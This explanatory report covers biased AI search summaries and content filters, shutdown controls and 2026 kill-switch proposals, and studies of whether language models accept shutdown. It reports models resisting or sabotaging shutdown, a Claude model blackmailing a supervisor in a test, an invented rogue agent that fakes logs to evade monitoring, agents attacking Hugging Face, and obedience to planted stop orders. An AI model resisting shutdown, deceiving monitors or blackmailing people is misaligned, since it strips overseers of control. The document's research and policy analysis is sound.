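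French users got similar results. *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans, Gemini, ChatGPT et Claude présentent des biais racistes* (Saliou, 2026) describes a video by the comedian Alicia C'est Tout, who searched for the same sentence about an Italian and then about an Algerian. The summary for the Italian included advice to enjoy his charm, but to trust her intuition if she felt unsafe. The summary for the Algerian gave the police's phone number in its second sentence.

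Reports differ on when this began. Hajdari (2026), in *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian*, says that users had been testing the feature since August 23, the date of the French video, but also quotes a reply from Google dated August 20. The earlier date fits the other evidence. Tangermann and Christian published their article on August 20 and credited a Reddit user with the discovery, and Mitra came across a post about it that night.

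Other companies' models had the same tendency. Saliou tested the chatbots Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude and found that all three favoured Western nationalities over several African ones, though to different degrees. All three presented Romani people as dangerous. Hajdari adds that Gemini reacted to the statement alone, while ChatGPT and Claude had to be asked directly.

Google agreed that the results "aren't what they should be" and promised improvements. Islam Channel's *I am alone with a Muslim* quotes more of the statement, in which Google adds that results vary a lot between searches and that the warnings "aren't unique to any one group". Shopifreaks' *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews* (2026) reports that Google also told Futurism, which published Tangermann and Christian's article, that the word "alone" had triggered a safety flag.

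The flag can't be the whole explanation, since the search about the Briton also contained "alone". Chance could explain some of the contrasts. If half of all such searches produced a warning regardless of nationality, one pair in four would have a friendly answer for the first person and a warning for the second, and people would share those pairs. The pattern also had exceptions, such as a search about a Haitian that returned the answer that nationality makes no difference. But chance by itself would produce as many warnings about Britons as about Algerians, and testers working separately in two languages found the same groups at a disadvantage. A few screenshots can't establish how large the difference was.

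Each warning was sensible on its own. It advised anyone who felt threatened to move to a safe place and call for help, and it insulted nobody. A filter for hateful text would have found none. The stereotype lay in which searches triggered the advice, so the safety message itself implied that some people were dangerous.

The safety flag may have magnified a small bias. If it compares a score with a threshold, as other classifiers do, a slight difference in score can have a large effect. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the word "alone" brings the score to 0.45, and learned associations add 0.03 for one nationality and 0.07 for another. The totals are 0.48 and 0.52, so only the second crosses the threshold, and one response suggests tea while the other gives the police's phone number.

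Google changed the answers quickly but unevenly. Shopifreaks reported that by August 23 searches about nationalities drew neutral responses, though one about a person from Virginia Beach still brought the warning. The French video appeared the same day, so the change may not have reached every language or every group. According to Hajdari, HuffPost was getting generic answers or requests for more context by August 26. The summary about Muslims reportedly now described being alone with one as "completely normal, safe" and mentioned the controversy.

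The problem may have returned for groups that were not in the news. Life.ru's *С белорусом — отдыхать, с аварцем — искать полицию* (October 2, 2026) describes AI Overviews that suggested pleasant ways to spend time with a Belarusian. For an Avar, a member of a mostly Muslim people from the Russian republic of Dagestan, they recommended assessing the threat and finding a crowded place. Life.ru receives Russian state funding, and a single report from it is weak evidence, but we would expect such results if Google had corrected particular searches and left the underlying associations in the model.

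### Filters that add their own bias

Classifiers that score how offensive a text is have long treated groups differently. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues examined tweets used to train such classifiers and found that annotators had labelled tweets in African American English (AAE) as offensive unusually often. Classifiers trained on those labels were up to twice as likely to flag a tweet if it was in AAE or the person who wrote it identified as African American. An annotator who doesn't know the dialect can mistake a friendly greeting for an insult, and the classifier then learns to treat the words in it as signs of abuse. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was in.

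Fortune (2019) asked Jigsaw, the Google company behind a toxicity classifier called Perspective, about this kind of bias. Jigsaw acknowledged that Perspective was susceptible to it but said the company had made great progress in reducing it. Jigsaw did not say where its annotators came from or whether it would give them more information about the people whose comments they labelled.

Mire and colleagues more recently tested reward models on texts written by people and found no consistent preference for standard English over AAE. Reward models score quality rather than harm, so this result doesn't show how today's content filters treat the dialect. But it suggests that developers should test each filter instead of assuming that the 2019 finding still holds or that someone has fixed the problem.

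An overall rate of wrong blocks can hide differences between dialects. Suppose 2% of harmless requests are in AAE, and a filter blocks 0.42% of those but only 0.042% of the rest. The overall rate is then about 0.05%, the same as for Anthropic's newer classifiers, even though harmless requests in AAE are blocked ten times as often as others. A developer would notice this only by measuring the rate separately for each dialect.

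Developers also filter text before a model learns from it, which can remove much more of some groups' language than others'. To build C4, a collection of web pages used to train its T5 models, Google dropped every page that contained any word from a public list of obscene and offensive terms. In 2021 Jesse Dodge and colleagues estimated that this had removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English.

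T5 was trained without those pages, but it was still one of the older models in which Hofmann and colleagues found covert stereotypes about AAE speakers. Filtering by word list keeps a page that expresses contempt for a group in polite standard English, but removes a page by a member of that group who swears. This filtering also leaves a model with less AAE to learn from, which may partly explain why the base models Yang tested were so much worse at predicting the dialect. However, nobody has separated this cause from the general scarcity of AAE in written text.

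### Slurs and the people who discuss them

Most people would not want a chatbot to use slurs, and a filter can look for them with a word list because they are specific words. But the list blocks legitimate uses as well as abuse. A woman who asks how to report a colleague for calling her a slur may need to quote it, as may a historian or a content moderator. Some people also use slurs for their own group without hostility.

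Classifiers often misread context, even though considering it should make them more accurate. In 2024 Rebecca Dorn and colleagues gave five language models texts that used LGBTQ+ slurs without intent to demean. The models often flagged texts by gender-queer writers as harmful. They did worst when the text contained signs that its writer belonged to the group the slur targets, even though such signs suggest that the text is probably harmless.

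A filter's mistakes can affect some groups more than others even if it wrongly blocks the same share of slur mentions from everyone. If members of a targeted group mention a slur in one message in 500 and other people do so in one in 10,000, the filter will wrongly block members of the group 20 times as often. They would be less able than others to get help with the abuse that the filter is supposed to reduce.

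How strictly to filter slurs depends on the product. A homework app for young children can block all slurs with little loss. The developer of a general chatbot could let users quote them and apply a stricter filter to the model's answers, where RLHF already makes gratuitous insults rare. This would let people ask for advice about abuse, though some abusive prompts would also reach the model.

### Measuring many answers

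Developers can find a pattern by counting, and Google could have found the Gemini problem this way with little effort. Before launch, it could have run the same search for each of about 195 nationalities. Around 25 searches per nationality, or about 5,000 in total, would usually be enough to distinguish a group that gets a warning half of the time from one that gets it 10% of the time. With so many comparisons, a few differences would arise by chance, so testers would need to repeat the searches that looked suspicious.

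Such a test covers only the groups on the list. The Avars have no country of their own, and few testers would have thought of Virginia Beach. *StereoTales* can find links that nobody predicted, but only between characteristics the researchers chose to record. Developers could widen the search after launch by counting characters and warnings in a sample of real answers. Systems that already look for misuse across many conversations do something similar.

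Someone also has to decide what the proportions should be. A developer might want half of all fictional secretaries to be women, or might want to match the real workforce, in which most secretaries in many countries are women. These aims can conflict, and developers can't use a statistical test to choose between them. Le Jeune and colleagues asked their raters separately whether an association was harmful and whether it was common in real life, since it can be both. The right proportion may also depend on the request. For example, a novelist writing about a London office in 1955 has good reason to want all the typists to be women.

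After choosing a target, a developer can add an instruction against stereotypes or fine-tune the model on more balanced examples, then repeat the count in every language it supports. This takes longer than blocking a bad answer, and until the work is finished the developer has to tolerate the pattern or withdraw the feature.

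## What does shutting down a language model stop?

Withdrawing a feature, as Google could have done with its search summaries, is a fairly mild shut-down control. All such controls stop good answers along with bad ones, so their value depends on how much of the output they stop is harmful and how early someone uses them.

### From one session to the power supply

Refineries and chemical plants have long had systems that halt a process when conditions become dangerous. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, CSET, 2026) describes how this idea carries over to AI. People can intervene at many levels, from the chips and buildings a model runs on to the software and networks it acts through. Each level has an "intervention owner", the organisation technically able to carry out a stop, which may not be the developer. Each level also has precise and blunt options. A network operator can block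 one internet address or thousands, and a data centre operator can disconnect one chip or all of them.

The table applies this to seven measures, ordered roughly from narrow to broad. The times are how long it takes to carry out a decision already made. OpenAI reported the rollback time, and the rest are rough estimates.

| Measure | Who can act | Time needed | Harmless use lost |
|---|---|---|---|
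| End a session | Developer's monitoring software, or the business running the chatbot | Seconds | The rest of one conversation or task |
| Block an account | Developer or business | Minutes | Everything else the customer does with the model |
| Disable a feature | Company running the product | Minutes to hours | One function, for all users |
| Roll back to an earlier version | Developer | About a day for GPT-4o | Whatever the newer version did better |
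| Withdraw a model | Developer, or a cloud company hosting it | Hours | All work that depends on that model |
| Disconnect chips | Data-centre or cloud operator | Minutes, if the operator knows which chips | Anything else running on them |
| Cut the power | Data-centre operator, electricity company | Minutes from inside the building, much longer from outside | Everything in the building, including other customers' systems |

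If a share q of the activity that a measure stops is harmful, the measure stops (1 − q)/q harmless uses for each harmful one. If an attacker uses an account almost entirely for harmful requests, q might be 0.9, so blocking the account stops one harmless request for every nine harmful ones. If a chatbot gives a bad answer once in 100,000 replies, withdrawing it stops 99,999 harmless replies for each bad one. The filter in the earlier example blocked far fewer at its 95% setting, about 53 harmless conversations for each harmful one. Withdrawing a whole model therefore makes sense only if its failures have become common or a single failure could be disastrous.

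False alarms limit how far companies can automate broad measures such as withdrawing a model. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI set a goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios. Suppose a monitor checks a million harmless tasks and raises a false alarm on one in 10,000. Ending the task after each alarm would make 100 users start again, while withdrawing the model each time would cut off every user 100 times.

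### Five steps in every stop

To stop a harmful process, someone has to notice it, attribute it to a particular system, decide what to do, act, and then verify that it has stopped. Feldgoise and colleagues list questions that correspond closely to the last four steps: where the incident comes from, which measure would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to check the result.

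The source of a bad answer can be hard to identify, because it may be the model, the system prompt, a business's own software or something a user typed. A company that guesses wrong may withdraw a model and find that the next one does the same under the same instructions. After a shutdown, a lack of visible activity is weak evidence that an agent has stopped, because it may have started other copies or obtained passwords its operator doesn't know about.

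A kill switch speeds up only one step in responding to a fault, the shutdown itself. Suppose a fault makes a model produce 1,000 harmful answers an hour, and the company needs ten hours to notice it, four to find the source, one to decide to shut the model down and one to do it. By then users have received 16,000 harmful answers. A switch that worked instantly would have prevented only 1,000 of them, while halving the time it took to notice the fault would have prevented 5,000.

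Several experts Hall interviewed for *What even is an AI kill switch?* make a similar point. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School thinks companies without the right policies "have no prayer", because they have to agree in advance how to respond. Kahana and Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, call for better monitoring.

### Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which by July 2025 also owned the social network X. Users of X could mention Grok's account in a post and get a public reply. On July 8, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and linked Jewish surnames with hatred of white people. Statements that xAI posted on July 8 and July 12 let readers follow the company's response through the five steps.

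The cause was an update that went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. xAI noticed "undesired responses" the next morning, so nobody at the company reacted for most of the night. The posts were public and thousands of people were sharing them, which made the problem easier to notice than it would have been in private chats, where each user sees only their own answers.

xAI took longer to find the cause. On July 8 it deleted an obvious candidate, a line in Grok's published system prompt that told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them. After testing the instructions piece by piece, the company blamed others, which the update had brought back from old code. One described Grok as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct, and another told it to match the tone of the post it was answering. As a result, Grok echoed extremist posts. xAI stressed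 that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. The change in instructions explains why the behaviour appeared overnight, but the instructions xAI quoted did not mention Jews or Hitler. That content must have come from users' posts and from what the model had learned.

xAI decided on a narrow stop. It suspended the account's text replies on X and left the rest of Grok running. By xAI's count, the update had been active for 16 hours, which means it ended at about 3 p.m. on July 8. The company also began to delete the posts and said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posted it, so it used a filter as well.

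On July 12 xAI said it had removed the old code and restructured the system, and promised to publish the new system prompt. Outsiders could read the prompt, but they had to trust the company that it had made the other changes and that the fault was gone.

Stopping the replies took 16 hours, even though this was close to an ideal case for a shut-down control. The failure was extreme and confined to one account, one company controlled everything involved, and users lost little when the replies stopped.

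### Why a slight bias is different

A hiring tool might shortlist 20% of applicants from one group and 18% of equally qualified applicants from another. No single rejection would look wrong. An employer would need about 6,000 applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 200 applications a month, half from each group, that would take five years. Among a million applicants from the second group, 20,000 would miss a shortlist because of the bias.

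The developer could find the difference much sooner by pooling results from all its customers, but it often doesn't know the applicants' groups or qualifications. Even if it found the bias, it would have trouble deciding what to do. Blocking accounts wouldn't help, because no user is causing the problem. A rollback may change nothing, because an earlier version of the model probably learned the same association from similar text. Employers who switched to a competitor's model might not escape the bias either, since *StereoTales* found many of the same harmful associations in models from several companies. To check that a fix worked, someone would have to collect thousands of applications again.

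Stopping the model can still be right once someone has found such a bias. An employer can suspend the tool while the developer works on it, which helps applicants if whoever reads their applications in the meantime is fairer. But stopping the model does little to help anyone find the bias, which is the difficult part.

Shutting down a model can work against a failure spread over millions of answers, as long as the failure appears suddenly. GPT-4o's flattery affected conversations of every kind, but it came with a single update, so users noticed it quickly and OpenAI could return to the previous version. When a habit grows slowly from one model to the next, as the mentions of goblins did, the company has no obvious moment to act and no clean version to restore.

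### What a stop leaves behind

Shutting down a language model stops new answers, but the earlier ones remain wherever people have put them. A student may have submitted an invented source, and a programmer may have built insecure code into a product. xAI could delete Grok's posts because it owned the network they were on, but it couldn't delete the screenshots and news reports, which soon affected the answers of its next model, Grok 4. On July 15, xAI explained that Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and sometimes found the joke about "MechaHitler".

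Shutting down a model also does not affect copies that people have already downloaded. A developer that has published open weights can stop running the model on its own servers, and a website can remove the file to prevent new downloads from that site. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) points out that the places where a system could run are therefore more numerous, smaller and less visible than those that could have produced it.

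Special chips could in theory make it possible to stop some of these copies. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that each data-centre chip could require a regular message from the authorities, perhaps every minute, and stop working without it. The authorities could then stop a downloaded model if it ran on such a chip. The scheme would not affect chips already in use, and a fault in the signal or an attack on it could halt every harmless program that depended on the new chips.

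Stopping a model also does not correct whatever made it fail. Retiring the Nerdy personality, for example, did not keep goblins out of GPT-5.5's outputs. Stopping a model does give the company time to look for the cause, but to do so the company needs to keep the model's parameters and the records of what it did, which it might otherwise be tempted to delete.

Shutting down a model can also cause harm. If a hospital uses a model to sort urgent messages, withdrawing it without warning may be more dangerous than the fault that prompted the shutdown. Businesses can prepare by keeping a second model or a manual procedure ready.

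### Why cutting the power is a weak last resort

Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND told Hall that unplugging computers at a local level is "probably technically trivial", and he thinks local measures could have been enough for the incidents so far. He thinks doing the same on a global scale would be almost impossible. In a paper from Brown University, Colgan and colleagues examined a case in between, where a moderately dangerous system is running on identifiable hardware in the United States. They conclude that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut its power.

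They illustrate the problem with an invented case. A medium-sized company licenses a leading model, fine-tunes it for commercial cyber operations and runs it as an agent on rented machines. The developer has no control over this version. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, creates new credentials for itself and demands payments disguised as consulting fees. It also sends the company false logs, so the company's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

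Colgan and colleagues describe six escalating responses, the last of which is cutting the grid connection. The first is monitoring, but the agent may conceal what it does. The developer or cloud provider can then revoke the agent's credentials, but may miss any that no human knows about. Shutting down the model fails if copies are running on machines outside the developer's control, as in the example. The data centre's operator could switch off the machines, but may be unwilling or impossible to reach, and a court order takes time. Authorities could try to have the building cut off from the internet, but they would have to reach many private companies, and the agent could stay online through a single missed connection.

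If all that fails, the electricity company can disconnect the building. But data centres have backup power for grid outages, and it kept them running in two recent events when their grid connection was cut. The authorities must also know where the agent is running, and it may have moved to computers abroad. The researchers call the grid "at best a weak backstop" and see the courts as the realistic route if private companies don't act voluntarily.

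These obstacles may not be independent, because a capable system could cause several of them by deceiving the people who would order a stop or by tampering with the computers that would carry it out. The power supply matters most when models resist being stopped, though whether today's models do so is a separate question. The paper also excludes agents that can move to other machines faster than anyone can detect them and order a stop, because cutting the power is unlikely to work against them.

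Most harmful chatbot answers can be dealt with without cutting off the electricity. The companies that ran Grok and GPT-4o wanted to stop the behaviour and had full control of the service, so they did not need an electricity company to step in. The Brown paper gives a strong argument against relying on the grid in an emergency, but it barely covers everyday measures.

### The proposals of 2026

After the incidents of summer 2026, politicians in several places proposed letting governments order a shutdown. The European Union already had a related rule.

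| | What it provides | Who could order a stop | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US House bill | Duty to be able to stop a model, and emergency orders | Department of Homeland Security | Introduced in July, in committee in mid-September, not law |
| California | Proposed shutdown protocols and emergency orders | The state | Recommendations only |
| United Kingdom | Proposed last-resort power over data centres and AI systems | A government minister | Opposed by the government |
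| EU AI Act | Stop function in high-risk systems | The person overseeing the system | Law since 2024, with a delay to the start date proposed |

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, is the most detailed. It covers companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from offering a model as a hosted service, if the computing power used to develop the model would cost more than $100 million. These companies would have to be able to stop the model, suspend particular users and shut the whole system down. The department would also consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving dependent services to an earlier version.

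Homeland Security could issue an order after a "covered incident". Such incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage, interference with a lawful shutdown, and loss of control, meaning that a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. The order would have to be proportionate. The company would preserve the model's parameters and activity records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm its compliance, which the department would then check. This covers most of the five steps, but companies would have up to 15 days to report an incident, which is slow if the government is supposed to act in an emergency.

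A slight bias in hiring would hardly ever meet these conditions, and Grok's posts probably wouldn't have either. Even the attack on Hugging Face might not, because the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and the attack grew out of an internal evaluation at OpenAI. The government could reply that agents attacking another company were no longer in a test, but the agents could keep running while lawyers argued about that.

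The penalties may also be too small to deter the largest companies. Ignoring a shutdown order could cost up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. A company that earns more than that from its model would lose more revenue by obeying than it would pay in fines, although the government could also go to court to enforce the order.

Rep. Ted Lieu introduced the bill, H.R. 9917, in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23. He told CNBC in August that Congress had to pass it "this year" because advanced models were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Hall reported on September 15 that it was still in committee, and in November Feldgoise and colleagues still described such laws as proposals. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends in January 2027.

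California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order on September 18. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) explains that the order told state agencies to recommend, by November 16, how the law could require a kill switch, an idea from a bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. The order itself did not give anyone the power to stop a model. The Governor of California's office published the resulting proposals with *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

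Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that the state would use this authority when a company refused to contain its system. Developers would also have to show that they can shut their models down, and report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of the current 15 days. Legislators can introduce new bills from December 7. The next governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law".

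British politicians tried to add a similar power to a bill on cyber security. Computer Weekly reported that 11 MPs supported an amendment by the Labour MP Alex Sobel to let a minister turn off data centres or AI systems that posed a catastrophic risk. ControlAI, the campaign group behind the amendment, describes it as a last resort in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Members of the House of Lords made similar demands.

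In September, the UK government rejected a call for an AI "kill switch". The Cabinet Office said the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*). It argued that blocking a model in Britain would not prevent people elsewhere from developing or misusing it. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) quotes the BBC's assessment that the proposal could still go through Parliament but was unlikely to become law. On November 30, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to unite behind the principle that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). This appeal for international agreement does not give British ministers the power to shut down a model.

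Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead requires developers of high-risk systems to give the people overseeing them a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings the system to a safe halt. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, so the rule covers a recruitment tool built on a language model, but usually not a general chatbot. It was due to apply to most such uses from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that to December 2027 at the latest. A recruiter could use the button to halt the biased tool described above at once, but would first need some reason to suspect a problem.

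### Should governments be able to order a stop?

The first argument for such a power is that companies have incentives not to shut down their own models. A company that does so loses customers and revenue, possibly to a competitor that keeps running, while much of the harm may fall on others, as it did on Hugging Face. Vermeer told Hall that the incentives are "just not aligned" with using a kill switch, even where building one is easy. Another argument is that no US law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models, as Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI points out in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

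Opponents doubt that officials would use the power to order a shutdown well. Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, consider it dangerously unclear who would give the order, what it would stop and when it would be justified. Definitions such as "loss of control" leave a lot to judgement, and officials would often have to decide before they knew the facts. Under the House bill, an appeal would not suspend the order. A company that used its full 48 hours to ask for reconsideration could then wait five more days for an answer, so a mistaken order could keep a model offline for a week.

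In June 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, which was something like a trial of this power. The government issued the order after a report of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. If Anthropic is right that the method gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, suspending the two models worldwide prevented very little harm.

Critics can fairly cite this order as blunt and poorly aimed. But it also weakens their case against the House bill, because the government acted without any kill-switch law. The bill would at least require a defined incident, a proportionate response, a report to Congress and a route to the courts. A method of bypassing safeguards would not by itself count as an incident. However, officials could still use export controls again instead of this more careful procedure.

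The British objection is strongest for open weights and for models that run abroad. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by the BBC, also thinks that switching off access in one country would do little to protect people there from superintelligent systems built in the United States. The objection is weaker for ordinary failures of a hosted service. If a chatbot is giving British users dangerous advice, blocking it in Britain protects them even if it stays available in France. In *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, Ross Kelly (2026) also reports concern that British companies rely too heavily on foreign technology. The more they depend on one foreign model, the more a shutdown would disrupt them, whichever government ordered it.

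Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision. The most useful parts of these proposals are therefore the less dramatic ones, such as California's idea of requiring developers to demonstrate a working shutdown. A company that has practised a shutdown can act faster, whether the decision is its own or a government's, and will already know which hospitals and businesses need a replacement.

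## Do language models accept being shut down?

Even a well-practised shutdown could go wrong if the system being stopped interfered. An ordinary chatbot can't interfere, because a language model computes only when a program runs it and can do nothing once the program stops running it. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that only produces text can at most output a request to stay on. An agent can also use software tools, and if those tools give it access to whatever would stop it, such as a scheduled job or an account setting, it can affect its own shutdown.

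In theory, an AI system could have a reason to avoid being shut down even without a survival instinct. Whether it has to write a report, win a game or cut costs, it will usually do worse if someone stops it halfway, so avoiding shutdown is useful for almost any goal. Philosophers call such aims instrumentally convergent. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of this for idealised agents. They showed that if shutdown is permanent, avoiding it is better on average under most possible reward functions.

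### The Palisade experiments

In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, tested whether real models behave this way. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes the test. An agent solved a list of maths problems on a computer, entering a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would shut the agent down. The researchers counted a run as resistance only if the agent answered later problems, so failed attempts to avoid the shutdown didn't count.

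*Existential Indifference* (2026) describes a study of 13 models in more than 100,000 trials. When the instructions did not mention shutdown, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling them to allow it reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when told to allow shutdown even if the task was unfinished, and in 2% when also told that allowing shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

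Zhang and colleagues note that the position of the instruction in the prompt also made a difference. That may be why *Existential Indifference* reports interference rates as high as 97% even with an explicit instruction not to interfere. Palisade concluded that clearer instructions reduce resistance but often do not eliminate it. Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* quotes Palisade's warning that real-world models will often face conflicting instructions.

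### Three explanations

Palisade admitted that it had no robust explanation. The models often wrote that they had acted to complete their tasks, according to The Week's *AI models may be developing a ‘survival drive’*. Palisade also suggested that models may prefer not to be shut down because they have learned that survival helps them reach their goals. Other explanations are that developers reward models for finishing tasks, and that the instructions were ambiguous because the user had also asked for the maths problems.

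If models resist shutdown because they have a drive to continue, they should resist even after the task is done, and resist more when the threat is greater. If they resist because the instructions are unclear, clearer instructions should stop the resistance.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (2025), using its own version of the experiment and a stricter measure. A run counted as compliant only if the model immediately requested the next problem, which triggered the shutdown. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 7% of 1,000 runs with the original instructions and in 84% when the instructions said in advance that it must allow a shutdown. It complied every time when the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over the maths problems and explained how to comply. It also complied in all 1,000 runs in which the researchers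 told it that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model.

With the original instructions, Gemini complied every time if the shutdown came after it had handed in its answers. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini gave the same results as Gemini with the clearest instructions and with the later shutdown, in 500 runs each. These results are good evidence against a strong drive to continue, at least in this setting, but they don't rule out a weak one. Even with no failures in 1,000 runs, the failure rate with those exact instructions could be as high as about 0.3%. Palisade had found that models that already resisted shutdown resisted modestly more when told they would never run again.

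Gemini's written reasoning suggests another source of confusion. In a third of the runs in which it did not follow the original instructions, its reasoning included the question of whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

The explanations based on task rewards and on ambiguity are compatible, since a model rewarded for finishing tasks may prioritize the task when its instructions conflict. In a discussion below the DeepMind post, one reader argued that this is the reasoning that worries people, because the model infers that a shutdown would stop it from reaching its goal, and only an explicit instruction outweighs that inference. One of the researchers replied that a model pursuing a goal from its prompt is much less dangerous than one with a lasting goal of its own, because the user can add a rule to the prompt that puts shutdown first. The two disagree mainly about whether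 such rules will keep working as models get better at long tasks.

The results of an Anthropic experiment are harder to blame on unclear instructions. A Claude 4 model read fictional emails indicating that a supervisor planned to shut it down, and tried to blackmail the supervisor. Most of the models Anthropic tested still tried blackmail when they had no explicit goal and the emails said that the replacement had the same priorities. Anthropic could not tell how much of this came from a desire to survive, faulty reasoning or suspicion of the set-up. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often in samples where it stated that the scenario was real (55.1%) than in those where it stated that it was a test (6.5%).

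### From resistance to catastrophe

Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, and that some future ones probably will too unless developers intervene. He disputes the further claim that systems would resist shutdown when continuing would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. He thinks Palisade's results offer little support for that claim because the task was harmless, the study tested only one task, most of the problem was with Grok 4, and clearer instructions removed the resistance in DeepMind's tests. He thinks most of the results for the other 12 models could even count as evidence against widespread resistance. That is fair for the runs with explicit instructions, but without them o3 and GPT-5 resisted about nine times in ten.

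Thorstad also thinks the theoretical argument needs further assumptions. An agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and a catastrophe would ruin many of them. A request to stop is also evidence that something is wrong. Suppose an agent thinks its plan has an 80% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 20% chance of doing 30 units of harm. Going ahead is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 units on average. If a supervisor can tell which case applies and will stop only the harmful plan, deferring to the supervisor is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 units on average. But an agent that is certain its plan is good gains nothing by deferring, and loses if the supervisor stops it by mistake.

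One formal argument for expecting models to resist shutdown assumes that training has no influence on what a model does in situations it has never encountered. Thorstad objects that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one. Models do generalise, but not always as developers would like, as shown by the experiments in which training models on bad advice about cars led them to suggest robbing a bank.

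He also worries that developers who fear resistance could make their systems worse. Carissa Cullen and colleagues have trained agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs, which removes a reason to avoid being stopped. In a simple game where an agent collects coins and can press a button to play for longer, such an agent chooses the short and long games equally often. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that this can mean collecting fewer coins. If the short game offered one coin and the long one 100, the agent would collect 50.5 on average, about half as many as an agent that always chose the long game.

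### Results on newer models

Two studies from late 2026 cover much more than a single task. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) ran 63,000 tests of how seven models responded to stop orders inserted into recordings of agents doing programming work. The models could check a digital signature to see whether an order came from their operator. They failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of tests, depending on the set of tasks. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2, the set with the highest overall rate of non-compliance. Its last column shows how often the models obeyed an unauthorised order planted in the task data.

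| Model | Did not comply, signature check available | Did not comply, no signature check | Obeyed a planted order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

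Without a signature check, an agent cannot reliably distinguish genuine orders from planted ones. Fable 5 ignored nearly all the planted orders but also disobeyed almost a quarter of the genuine ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed most orders of both kinds. Outsiders could easily sabotage a model that obeyed every order to stop, so perfect obedience in a test without signatures would not necessarily be a good result.

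Doubts about authority do not explain every failure. In recordings of real developers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and found it valid. Some models tried to finish their work before stopping. When told in an order that the budget was almost used up, Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

Zhang and colleagues found much more resistance when they left the decision to the agent. In each of their 142 scenarios, a simulated user raises a problem, and the agent discovers that the solution would shut down, replace, restrict or retrain it. The user then lets the agent decide what to do. Fifteen models resisted in 26.4% of 6,944 runs, with rates ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 70% of these cases, the step the user needed never happened.

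The broad definition of resistance includes agents that protested and then complied, and agents that handed the decision back to the user, which is often sensible. But Gemini 3.1 Pro disobeyed only about 1% of verifiable orders in one study and resisted in nearly two thirds of the runs in the other, mostly by blocking the outcome. Whether an agent will follow an order to stop is therefore a poor predictor of what it will do when nobody gives the order.

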